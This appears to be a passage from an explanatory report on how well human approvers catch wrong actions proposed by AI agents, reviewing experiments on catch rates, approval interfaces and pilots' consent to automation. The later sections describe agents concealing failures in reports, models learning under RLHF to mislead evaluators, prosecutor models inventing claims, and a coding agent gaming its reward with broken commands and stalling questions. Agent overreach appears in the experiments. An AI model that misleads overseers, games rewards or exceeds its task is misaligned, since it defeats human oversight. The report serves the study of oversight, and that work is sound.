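Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which many countries require (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). The system adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

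The shop could do something similar. Somebody other than the finance manager would write wrong proposals, such as a refund to a customer who has already had one, and the gate would mix them in with real requests. The executor would have a list of the planted proposals and would not pay any that the manager approved. The shop would then divide the number he refused by the number it planted. Reid and colleagues suggest using known bad outputs and replays of past near misses as well as invented errors. They advise having people judge old cases without a known answer with plenty of time, then comparing those judgements with what approvers catch under their normal load.

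The shop needs a fair number of planted errors to estimate the manager's catch rate precisely. If he catches 30 out of 50, his measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. With 120 out of 200, it narrows to 53–67%. If he handles 100 requests a week and one in 50 is planted, reaching 50 planted errors takes about half a year. The shop could plant more, but each one takes up his time and tires him a little.

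The planted errors may also be easier to catch than the real ones. Whoever writes them can include only mistakes they have thought of, and nobody at the shop would have thought of the thirty-one telephone refunds beforehand. If the manager catches 90% of misspelt names and doubled amounts, the shop still doesn't know how well he catches other errors. Reporting a separate rate for each type of error at least shows which types were tested.

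Planting errors also changes what it measures. If one real proposal in 200 is wrong and the shop plants an error in every 50th request, the manager meets errors about five times as often as before. Becker and colleagues tested the effect of planted targets on students searching for a T among Ls, where only a tenth of the displays had a T. They added 50 displays with feedback, scattered among the others for some students and grouped together for the rest. Both versions helped the students find more of the ordinary Ts without noticeably more false alarms. A later experiment traced the benefit to a sense that targets were more common, rather than to the feedback alone.

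So the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be without the planted errors, and it may drop once the test ends. That is a reason to keep planting them, though the benefit has limits. In Becker and colleagues' work, detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research in which bursts of frequent targets raised false alarms along with detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

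Approvers also react to being tested. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the results to judge performance, and that people change their behavior to score well on any measure that becomes a target. If the finance manager's bonus depends on his catch rate, he can raise it by rejecting anything that looks slightly odd. The shop would notice only if it also tracked his false rejections.

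### Timing the reviews

Review times take almost no effort to collect, and collecting them doesn't require deceiving anyone. If the finance manager approves a list of 412 names three seconds after opening it, he hasn't read it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complicated.

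A short review can still be a good one. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people took a median of 33 seconds to decide with the most elaborate screen and 39 seconds with a plain chronological log of the same facts. The faster group also approved fewer unsafe proposals, although that difference was uncertain. Experience can shorten reviews too, since someone who has seen a thousand refund lists knows where to look. But *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people answer "nothing there" faster and miss more of them. Review times alone don't show which of these explains a short review.

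A long review doesn't prove that the reviewer was paying attention, either. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the time to complete a review grew about three and a half times as reviewers gained experience, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. *Habituation at the Gate* attributes this to pull requests waiting longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. A company that recorded only the total time would have concluded that its reviewers were becoming more careful. The shop should measure review time from when the manager opens a request, though even that may include time he spends away from it.

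Review times are more useful when compared with how often the manager catches planted errors. Suppose he catches most of them when he spends over twenty seconds on a request and hardly any when he spends under five. The shop then has a reason to worry about the approvals he makes in under five seconds. But disabling the "Approve" button for twenty seconds might not help. Becker and colleagues note that in visual search, forcing people to wait before they answered did not get rid of the extra misses.

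## Experiments on whether approvers stop wrong actions

The catch rates of 13.6% and 59.6% used in the calculations above come from two August 2026 experiments. In each, researchers planted wrong actions among an AI agent's requests and counted how many of the planted actions people stopped.

### One dangerous command per session

The 13.6% figure comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their answers to permission requests. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

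Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused. With a sample this large, the 95% confidence interval is narrow, at about 12% to 16%. (Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.)

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which may well be due to fatigue. Another possible explanation is that people who approve requests without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner than people who read each one. If the software didn't choose the moment of the swap at random, the late commands may have gone mostly to people who had never been reading. Anthropic doesn't report how the software chose the moment, or how many testers saw the command that late.

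It doesn't report a false rejection rate either, so the testers' 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous requests doesn't show whether they noticed the danger. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3% of permission requests. If the testers refused harmless requests at that rate, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, so some of them were noticing the danger. But if they also refused 13.6% of harmless requests, they weren't distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones.

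The testers also had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and deleting a folder in a test environment hurts nobody. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. This suggests that developers with their own project at stake would do better than the testers. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than they would at work, which would make 13.6% too high.

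Anthropic doesn't list the dangerous commands or say how much programming experience the testers had, and someone who can't read a shell command can hardly be expected to refuse it. The results were not peer reviewed, and a low human catch rate helps Anthropic sell its automated reviewer. Still, an outside vendor did the recording, and the count is simple. The result is good evidence that people who are busy with a paid coding task and have nothing of their own at risk will approve most of what they are shown, but it is much weaker evidence about a finance manager protecting his own budget.

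### Eighteen actions on a simulated day

Yan asked US residents who worked outside the software industry to approve the actions of a simulated assistant. Each participant received $10 and spent about eleven minutes on the study, mostly supervising the assistant through one simulated day. The assistant organized their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their trip plans in the evening.

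The planner proposed 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for. Every approval request described the action in plain words and gave the amount, the recipient or the data involved.

After exclusions that Yan had registered in advance, 113 people remained, divided among three designs:

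- Under per-action approval, 34 people allowed or refused each of the 18 actions.
- Under model-filtered approval, an AI model had judged every action beforehand. It let eight through and sent ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. This group had 44 people.
- Under user-written rules, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside all four kinds and ran automatically.

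People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and those with the model filter blocked 53.9%. The filter had sent every case of overreach to a person, so the second figure also measures human decisions. The six-point gap could easily be chance with groups this small. User-written rules blocked 97 of 245 overreach actions, or 39.6%. After adjusting for the action and the order of presentation, Yan estimated that the blocking rate with rules was 20.1 points lower than with per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with the model filter. Only the difference from per-action approval remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

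The rules did badly because most of them left the decision for later. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions came back to people as requests, and they approved 133 of them, or two-thirds. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. The "never" rules blocked the other 31, but also blocked 11 actions that the user needed.

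The approval rates for the seven actions look like this:

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Model filter | User-written rules, where the rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
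| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The clearest missed chance involved private information. No task that day required reading any, so a "never" rule would not have interfered with the work. Ten people chose that rule, two chose "allow", and 23 chose "ask". Those 23 then received 46 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages, and approved 32. People also went against answers they had given minutes earlier, before the simulated day began, about whether an assistant should take actions like these. When a request matched something they had said it should never do, and their rule was "ask", they still approved it 24 times out of 56.

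People who chose "never" didn't see the request, which left the more permissive people to answer. This affects the right-hand column of the table, but it can't explain the 39.6%, which includes everything the "never" rules blocked. If the people with rules had refused their requests as often as the people under per-action approval did, they would have stopped about 61% of the overreach, so almost the whole shortfall comes from how they answered when asked.

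The reason they answered so leniently is unknown and can't be determined from Yan's design. Perhaps they saw writing the rules as the protective step and took a later request as proof that the protection worked. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, even though one group let considerably more through. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but after counting the time spent writing them, they saved only about 13 seconds, which was not significant.

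Yan acknowledges several weaknesses in the study. Participants were assigned at random at first, but Yan later recruited extra people only for the user-written rules group, to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, only 16 were in that group, and the gap between user-written rules and per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25 points. The study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to an institutional ethics board, but participants gave informed consent and no real account or money was involved. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment compares whole designs rather than individual features. In the study's favour, Yan predicted in advance that rules would save time and match people's stated preferences better than the model filter did, and reported that both predictions failed.

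### Checking code that is already written

Deciding whether to merge an agent's code is harder, because the request may not show the error at all. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, meaning the code passed the tests but broke a written requirement or failed on an unusual case. Participants were told at the start that the tests covered only basic functions.

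People handed the work over when they were satisfied with it. This is close to a merge gate, except that they could also repair the code themselves. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on one that involved totalling a member's charges.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person's ratings with that person's own average. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so five more minutes of checking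 might not have exposed the missed defects.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the pattern holds more widely, a company gains more by choosing an approver who understands the subject than by choosing one who is used to AI agents.

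The catch rate also rose during the experiment, from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. In between, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. That feedback may have made them more careful, but every participant received it, so the improvement could also have come from practice. A visible failure may have had a briefer effect. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failed tests, people fixed it 12 times out of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it once in 11. Dissanayake and colleagues found that this difference survived an adjustment for the difficulty of the tasks, but eleven tasks from six people are weak evidence. A company that plants errors to keep approvers alert still has reason to test whether the alertness lasts for only one request.

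### Pilots who had to consent

Aviation researchers studied the same problem long before AI agents existed, with experts whose main job was to stay in control. In Olson and Sarter's experiment on management by consent, 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents. During each descent, air traffic control sent clearances (instructions to change altitude, speed or route), and the pilot decided whether to let the aircraft's automation carry them out. Every descent contained one planted conflict that a pilot should have caught.

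Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, define the two main kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong because it breaks a rule or another constraint on the flight, or because it is impossible, like a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine but the automation carries it out badly, doing less or more than the pilot expects, or acting in an unexpected way.

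The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts, and worst of all when the automation did more than they expected. Olson gives an example from real cockpits, where some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the approach when a pilot selects a different runway. Pilots don't expect the deletion, so they often don't look for it. Olson explains that pilots in automated cockpits tend to check particular instruments to confirm that what they expected has happened, and an extra action doesn't change those readings.

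This is overreach in an older setting. At the shop, a finance manager who had approved refunds would check that they were right. He would be less likely to notice that the planner had also closed 412 support tickets, because he would have no reason to look at them.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) reports that high trust in air traffic control contributed to pilots missing conflicts, as one would expect, but so did low trust in the automation. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation had used it less and couldn't predict what it would do. Both Olson's dissertation and the later article with Sarter attribute much of the problem to pilots' inability to predict the automation's behavior and to the poor feedback it gave them.

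Approving an entry someone else prepared may also make a person less aware of the situation. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study, very probably the same experiment, in which some pilots had software that loaded clearances into the flight computer for them. These pilots were less likely to notice a clearance to descend to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft then climbed, some of them lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot. Hahn and Hansman, in *Experimental Studies on the Effect of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, had found signs of the opposite. They also sent pilots unacceptable clearances, and their results, from a small sample, suggested that automatic loading might improve detection because it freed pilots to think about what the clearance meant. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether pilots use the time saved to examine the clearance.

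Experts can also accept bad advice from a machine when checking it would take more work than they can manage. Olson cites a study of a cockpit planning aid that sometimes didn't account for where dangerous weather was heading. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

Set side by side, the experiments on AI agents give a wide range of catch rates:

| Experiment | Who checked | What was wrong | How common it was | Catch rate |
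|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A plainly dangerous command | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | Silent defects in finished code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Yan, user-written rules | 35 people outside the software industry | Overreach | 7 of 18 actions | 39.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, barest screen | 20 volunteers | Unsafe actions | Half | 45.0% |
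| Yan, per-action approval | 34 people outside the software industry | Overreach | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, most elaborate screen | 20 volunteers | Unsafe actions | Half | 75.8% |

Among experiments in which people approved actions one at a time, with no special screen to help them, the two results furthest apart are 13.6% and 59.6%. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap, and the data rule out only some of them.

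Session length explains very little of the 46-point gap between the two groups' catch rates. Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 before the dangerous command appeared. But even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, so excluding the long sessions narrows the gap by only three or four points.

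The definition of a wrong action should have favoured the testers, because anyone who understands a plainly dangerous command should refuse it, whereas many people would welcome an assistant's call to the airport to confirm a flight. Thirty of the 34 people under per-action approval allowed that call, and Yan counted each as a miss. Without it, their catch rate would be about 68%, and the gap would be wider. However, some of Yan's catches may reflect personal preference rather than vigilance. Someone might refuse a $25 lounge pass because they never buy lounge passes, without noticing that it was outside the task. The same people refused only 5.9% of the actions they needed, so they weren't refusing at random.

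How often requests are wrong could greatly affect whether approvers stop them. Bad actions were common in nearly all of these experiments, and half of the outputs people judged in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) were wrong. Only Anthropic's testers saw just one bad request per session. If approvers react to rare errors as people do in visual search, the shift calculated earlier would lower 59.6% to about 24%, most of the way to 13.6%.

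Yan's own data provide a partial check on this. Overreach made up 39% of the requests people saw under per-action approval, 70% with the model filter and 52% with user-written rules. People refused 60%, 54% and 33% of those overreaching requests, respectively, so seeing a larger share of wrong requests didn't make them refuse more. Because the shares range only from 39% to 70%, the comparison can't show what happens when one request in fifty is wrong. Frequent errors don't guarantee vigilance either, since half of the plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* had flaws and most people trusted the flawed ones.

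The requests also differed in wording and subject. Yan's participants read "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", which takes no technical knowledge to understand, while the testers read a command. Everyone also has some idea of what they want done with their email and their money. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, whereas the testers had a coding task to finish and the requests interrupted it. This last difference may be the most important, since the pilots, who had an aircraft to fly, also missed more when they were short of time. But no experiment here has varied the wording, the subject and the approver's other work separately, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

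In a fairly cheap first experiment, researchers could show one group Yan's 18 plain-language requests, which include seven cases of overreach, and show another group 18 requests with only one. They could give half of each group other work to do while they review the requests.

We can't assume that any of these catch rates apply to the finance manager. The participants could find every planted error by reading what was in front of them, comparing it with the task or testing the code, but he spotted the thirty-one repaid customers from memory.

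## What the approver is shown and who writes it

The finance manager remembered the phone calls, but an approver often has only the request to go on, and the planner usually wrote it. If the planner has misread the refund policy, its explanation will contain the same mistake. The approver can rely on the stored tool call for the tool name, payee and amount, but the reason for the payment and the account of what the planner checked still come from the planner.

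AI models are good at persuading people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded in 83% of trials and human persuaders in 65%. A record of helpful advice made the AI persuaders more successful but did not clearly help the human ones. The participants weren't approving an agent's actions, so the percentages don't apply to approval gates. The results do suggest that an approver will be more likely to accept a bad plan from a planner that has been right for weeks.

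Agents' explanations are sometimes false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents wrote reports that concealed their failures, and gave reasons for their actions that were not the real ones.

### What a request should contain

An approver needs to know what will happen, to whom, for how much, whether anyone can undo it, what the planner assumed, and what other records show. Most of this need not come from the planner:

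| Item | In the refund example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | Pay money to cards | The stored call |
| Target | Which customers and which cards | The stored call |
| Amount | Each payment and the total | The executor, which adds them up |
| Reversibility | Whether the shop can get the money back | A note the shop wrote when it set up the tool |
| Assumptions | What counts as "charged twice" | The planner, checked against the script |
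| Outside evidence | What the card processor recorded | Records the planner can't edit |

A poor request for the refunds might read:

> Refund all customers affected by the duplicate delivery charge. Every customer has been checked against the order database and is eligible. Approving now will resolve the complaints quickly.

A better one would read:

In one example, the approver is shown a request to pay 412 refunds of $8.00 each, $3,296.00 in total, to the cards used for the orders. The shop could undo this only by asking each customer to return the money. The request is based on the assumption that "charged twice" means two delivery charges on one order, and the card processor's records show two delivery charges on all 412 orders. It lists the order database and card processor as records read, and the finance team's own repayments and the support inbox as records not read. The approver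 can open the full list, the script and five sample orders.

The poor request may be accurate in every detail, since the order database records all 412 customers as having paid twice. But it gives the manager no number to question and doesn't show where the planner failed to look. The line about unread records in the better request would probably have reminded him of the phone calls. Software can write that line by comparing the run's access log with a list of the places where the shop records payments. Somebody has to draw up the list, but they don't have to foresee this particular mistake.

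The longer request also takes longer to read, as did the most elaborate of Hossain and colleagues' approval screens.

### Three studies of Magentic-UI

Microsoft Research has tested how the presentation of an agent's work affects the people who check it. Its research system, Magentic-UI, browses websites, runs code and handles files for a user, and asks for approval before taking irreversible actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies from February 2026, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

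In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plans, take over its browser or try again. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Participants noticed this three times but still didn't get the right answer. Another task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and only one of nine attempts failed. In that attempt, the participant had also ordered two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

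The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
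|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23. Each type of summary also came with its own tasks, so the specification may have done best because its errors were easier to spot.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. Users could click a requirement to see the relevant part of the agent's log and the matching screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged some answers with this interface and some with a version of the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the results and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8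 large.

| Outcome | Ordinary interface | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

With the new interface, people made two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the improvement came from rejecting fewer correct answers. People who missed an error also felt surer of themselves with the new interface.

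Samples this small give imprecise estimates. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate decline to a large improvement. The interval for time is consistent with no effect, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. The confidence comparison is based on 11 missed errors per interface, and the calculation treats several judgements by one person as if they came from different people. Twelve participants are enough to discover that people make a certain kind of mistake and to hear their reasons for it, but too few to measure how often other people would make it.

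Participants also judged finished answers instead of actions awaiting approval. They could browse the web freely, and many redid the task, which an approver with forty other requests is unlikely to do. The researchers think redoing the task may have narrowed the difference between the interfaces.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had taken a sensible approach. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

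Sensible steps are some evidence that an answer is right, since an agent that takes the wrong approach will probably get the wrong answer. But an agent can also follow the right steps and get the wrong answer, and a summary that looks the same in both cases can't help an approver tell them apart. For the aquarium task, the right approach is to look up the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and compare the result with the cost of the passes. An agent that invents the youth price follows the same steps, and a flowchart of its run looks almost identical to a flowchart of a correct run.

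Participants also trusted the answer partly because it came with evidence, which they did not always open. In the third study, they tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

The ticks could also be wrong. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. The researchers suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The better layout made the agent's claims easier to read but added no independent information about whether they were true.

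Hiding the agent's process from the approver entirely doesn't solve the problem. Several participants felt lost when the specification separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them, and they went back to the full log more often. They wanted an overview with details they could open. They also wanted to see what the agent had looked for but not found, which only the specification had shown clearly.

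### Remedies at the moment of decision

A position paper by Mitchell and colleagues collects many ways to help approvers think before deciding. It draws on research about other kinds of automation and does not test any of these methods at an approval gate.

People tend to agree with a recommendation they see before they have formed an opinion. Writing down a view first gives the approver something to compare with the planner's recommendation. The finance manager might type how many refunds he expects and who should not receive one, and the second question could well remind him of the phone calls. The written answer also helps an auditor later. But it takes a minute or two of thought, which is reasonable for one batch of $3,296 but far too long for each of 412 payments of $8. It also does little for an approver who knows too little to have a view. People may dislike the practice, too. Mitchell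 and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that don't discourage overreliance.

**Showing alternatives.** A gate that offers only "approve" and "refuse" doesn't show the approver what else the planner could have done. In the first Magentic-UI study, four participants wanted to answer an approval request with a different suggestion. In the second, participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. In the third, an interface that included the list did not help participants catch more errors, so the list's benefit is unproven. If the planner writes the alternatives, it can easily make its own choice look best by listing poor ones beside it. The shop could instead have software run the query under both readings of "charged twice" and show which customers appear in only one result. This takes some of an engineer's time and gives the manager more to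 read.

**Forced delay.** Some designs keep the "Approve" button inactive for a few seconds. (Mitchell and colleagues use a similar name for a different design, in which users decide whether and when to see the AI's output.) The case for a forced wait is weak. As noted earlier, waiting didn't fix the extra misses in visual search. In the third Magentic-UI study, people who missed an error had spent about as long on the answer as people who caught one (252 seconds against 271 with the ordinary interface, and 234 against 230 with the new one). Time helps only if the approver uses it to look in the right place. A 20-second wait on each of 100 requests would also take 33 minutes of the finance manager's day.

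**Grouping related actions.** Reviewing a finished unit of work as a whole, with every change marked, lets an approver compare actions that look harmless one by one. An approver can also spot a duplicate in a list of 412 names that they would miss in separate requests. But a summary of the group can hide a mistake in a single step, as happened in the Magentic-UI studies, and one click approves everything. A sensible compromise is to group payments of the same kind and put the unusual ones at the top.

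**Automatic checks.** Software can confirm that the total is right, that no card appears twice and that each refund goes to the original card. These checks need no judgement, and people in the third study used part of their limited attention on checks like them. This remedy has the clearest logic, although its effect on catch rates at a gate is also untested. The main risk is that the approver takes a row of ticks as proof that everything is fine, so each tick should show what the software compared, as in "412 of 412 cards match the original order". The software should check the executor's records, not the planner's summary, and mark anything it can't confirm as unknown. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions, which could have exposed the missing side dish if the log recorded the cart itself.

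### Do approvals teach planners to get approved?

So far the planner's explanation has been misleading by accident. Mitchell and colleagues argue that training could make misleading explanations more common, even if no developer wants them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train models on human feedback, and they judge deployed agents partly by how users respond.
2. Approvers become less careful as they tire or lose track of what the agent is doing.
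3. Developers treat the resulting careless approvals as evidence of good work.
4. Training on those approvals favours whatever a careless approver accepts, such as confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim.
5. Such summaries and plans make approvers less careful still, and the cycle repeats.

The first premise is well supported in general. For example, in Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says it turns users' responses into a training signal and can release an updated model every five hours. The evidence on fatigue and habit in earlier sections supports the second premise, with the reservations given there. Mitchell and colleagues don't establish whether any company trains planners on answers to permission requests, as the third premise requires. The fourth premise has attracted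 the most research.

#### The 2024 experiment and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training can make wrong answers harder to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, developers build a reward model that predicts those ratings, and the language model learns to score well on it. Wen and colleagues distinguished whether an output is correct (R\*), whether a person judges it correct (R^human), and the score used in training (R^train). Training raises R^train. If people and the reward model share a weakness, such as a bias toward confident arguments, R^human can also rise while R\* stays the same.

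They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. Forty-five people, working under time limits of three or ten minutes, then judged outputs from before and after training. On tasks that both versions got wrong, the evaluators' catch rates fell sharply:

| Task | Training signal | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model built for this task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
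| Story questions | Reward model built on general chatbot ratings | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Correctness barely improved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

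A later check casts doubt on how much this reveals about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious bugs in the code. The software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the researchers restored the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

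Their rerun covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. A further run used the newer model but still left the text out. Accuracy hardly improved, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the missing text can't fully explain that pattern. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team regarded the limited information as part of the design, because real evaluators also can't read everything. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback creates an incentive to mislead and has done so in real products, but they doubt the size of the effect in the 2024 experiment.

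The bug is about as relevant to approval gates as the original result. The reward model was given the argument without the story, much like a finance manager who sees the planner's explanation but not the payment records. Both can reward only what sounds right. The rerun suggests that honest work earns more reward when the judge has access to the evidence, although the judge in the rerun was a model and the task was answering questions.

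#### Rewarding persuasion directly

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Small models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence, and another AI model played the juror. The prosecutor earned its reward almost entirely by raising the juror's estimate that the defendant should be convicted, whether or not its claims were true.

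After 100 training steps, prosecutors facing a sceptical juror invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one. They invented fewer against a neutral juror. If planners respond to people in the same way, an approver who only demands a more convincing explanation could get one with more invented claims. Honest arguments also worked, but the reward didn't distinguish them from dishonest ones. Some of the inventions weren't deliberate, since the models became worse at recognising their own false claims as training went on. Teaching them to detect fabrications didn't reliably help. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable arguments with honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics.

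This experiment shows that rewarding persuasion alone can produce fabrication, but not that rewarding approvals has the same effect, because every juror was an AI model and real developers usually reward more than changing someone's mind.

#### What live training has shown

Jackson and colleagues give Cursor's own account of how the agent in its product learned to exploit two gaps in the reward. The company discarded examples with broken commands, so the agent learned to produce broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor says it fixed both problems.

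Neither trick persuaded anyone to accept bad work, and the second went against Mitchell and colleagues' prediction because it added friction instead of removing it. The behavior that training encourages depends on the details of the reward. Cursor argues that real users are hard to fool for long because they have work to finish, and that each trick alerts the company to a fault in its training. This is plausible for code that visibly fails, but a customer who receives a second $8 refund may never mention it, so the approval would stay in the training data as a success.

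The disagreement is therefore largely about what developers count as success. A persuasive explanation is as good as a correct action if they count approvals, but not if they count what an audit finds a month later. Audits, however, are slow and expensive. Mitchell and colleagues accept that human feedback can be useful in training, provided developers check approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the agent.

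The full cycle remains a conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for it by tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. Such a change could have other causes, so a developer would also need to compare planners trained with and without the approval data, using the same approvers and planted errors.

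## What approval gates have done in real deployments

In the experiments, researchers planted errors and counted how many the approvers missed. Nobody has such a list of errors for agents deployed in companies, and the public record consists mostly of errors that approvers missed. When a finance manager refuses a bad payment, the money stays where it is and nobody reports it. When he approves one, customers may complain, a journalist may write about it, and someone may add it to a database of AI incidents.

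Calculating a catch rate requires counting the harmful actions approvers stopped as well as those they let through. Suppose a database lists only the 40 harmful actions that approvers let through. It would look the same whether they had stopped another 10, for a catch rate of 20%, or another 3,960, for a catch rate of 99%.

Asking users what went wrong doesn't fill the gap. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure in how the agent had handled the task, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds of failure that the researchers had collected from Reddit. When each participant then read about five of these kinds, with a concrete example of each, every kind turned out to have happened to at least one participant.

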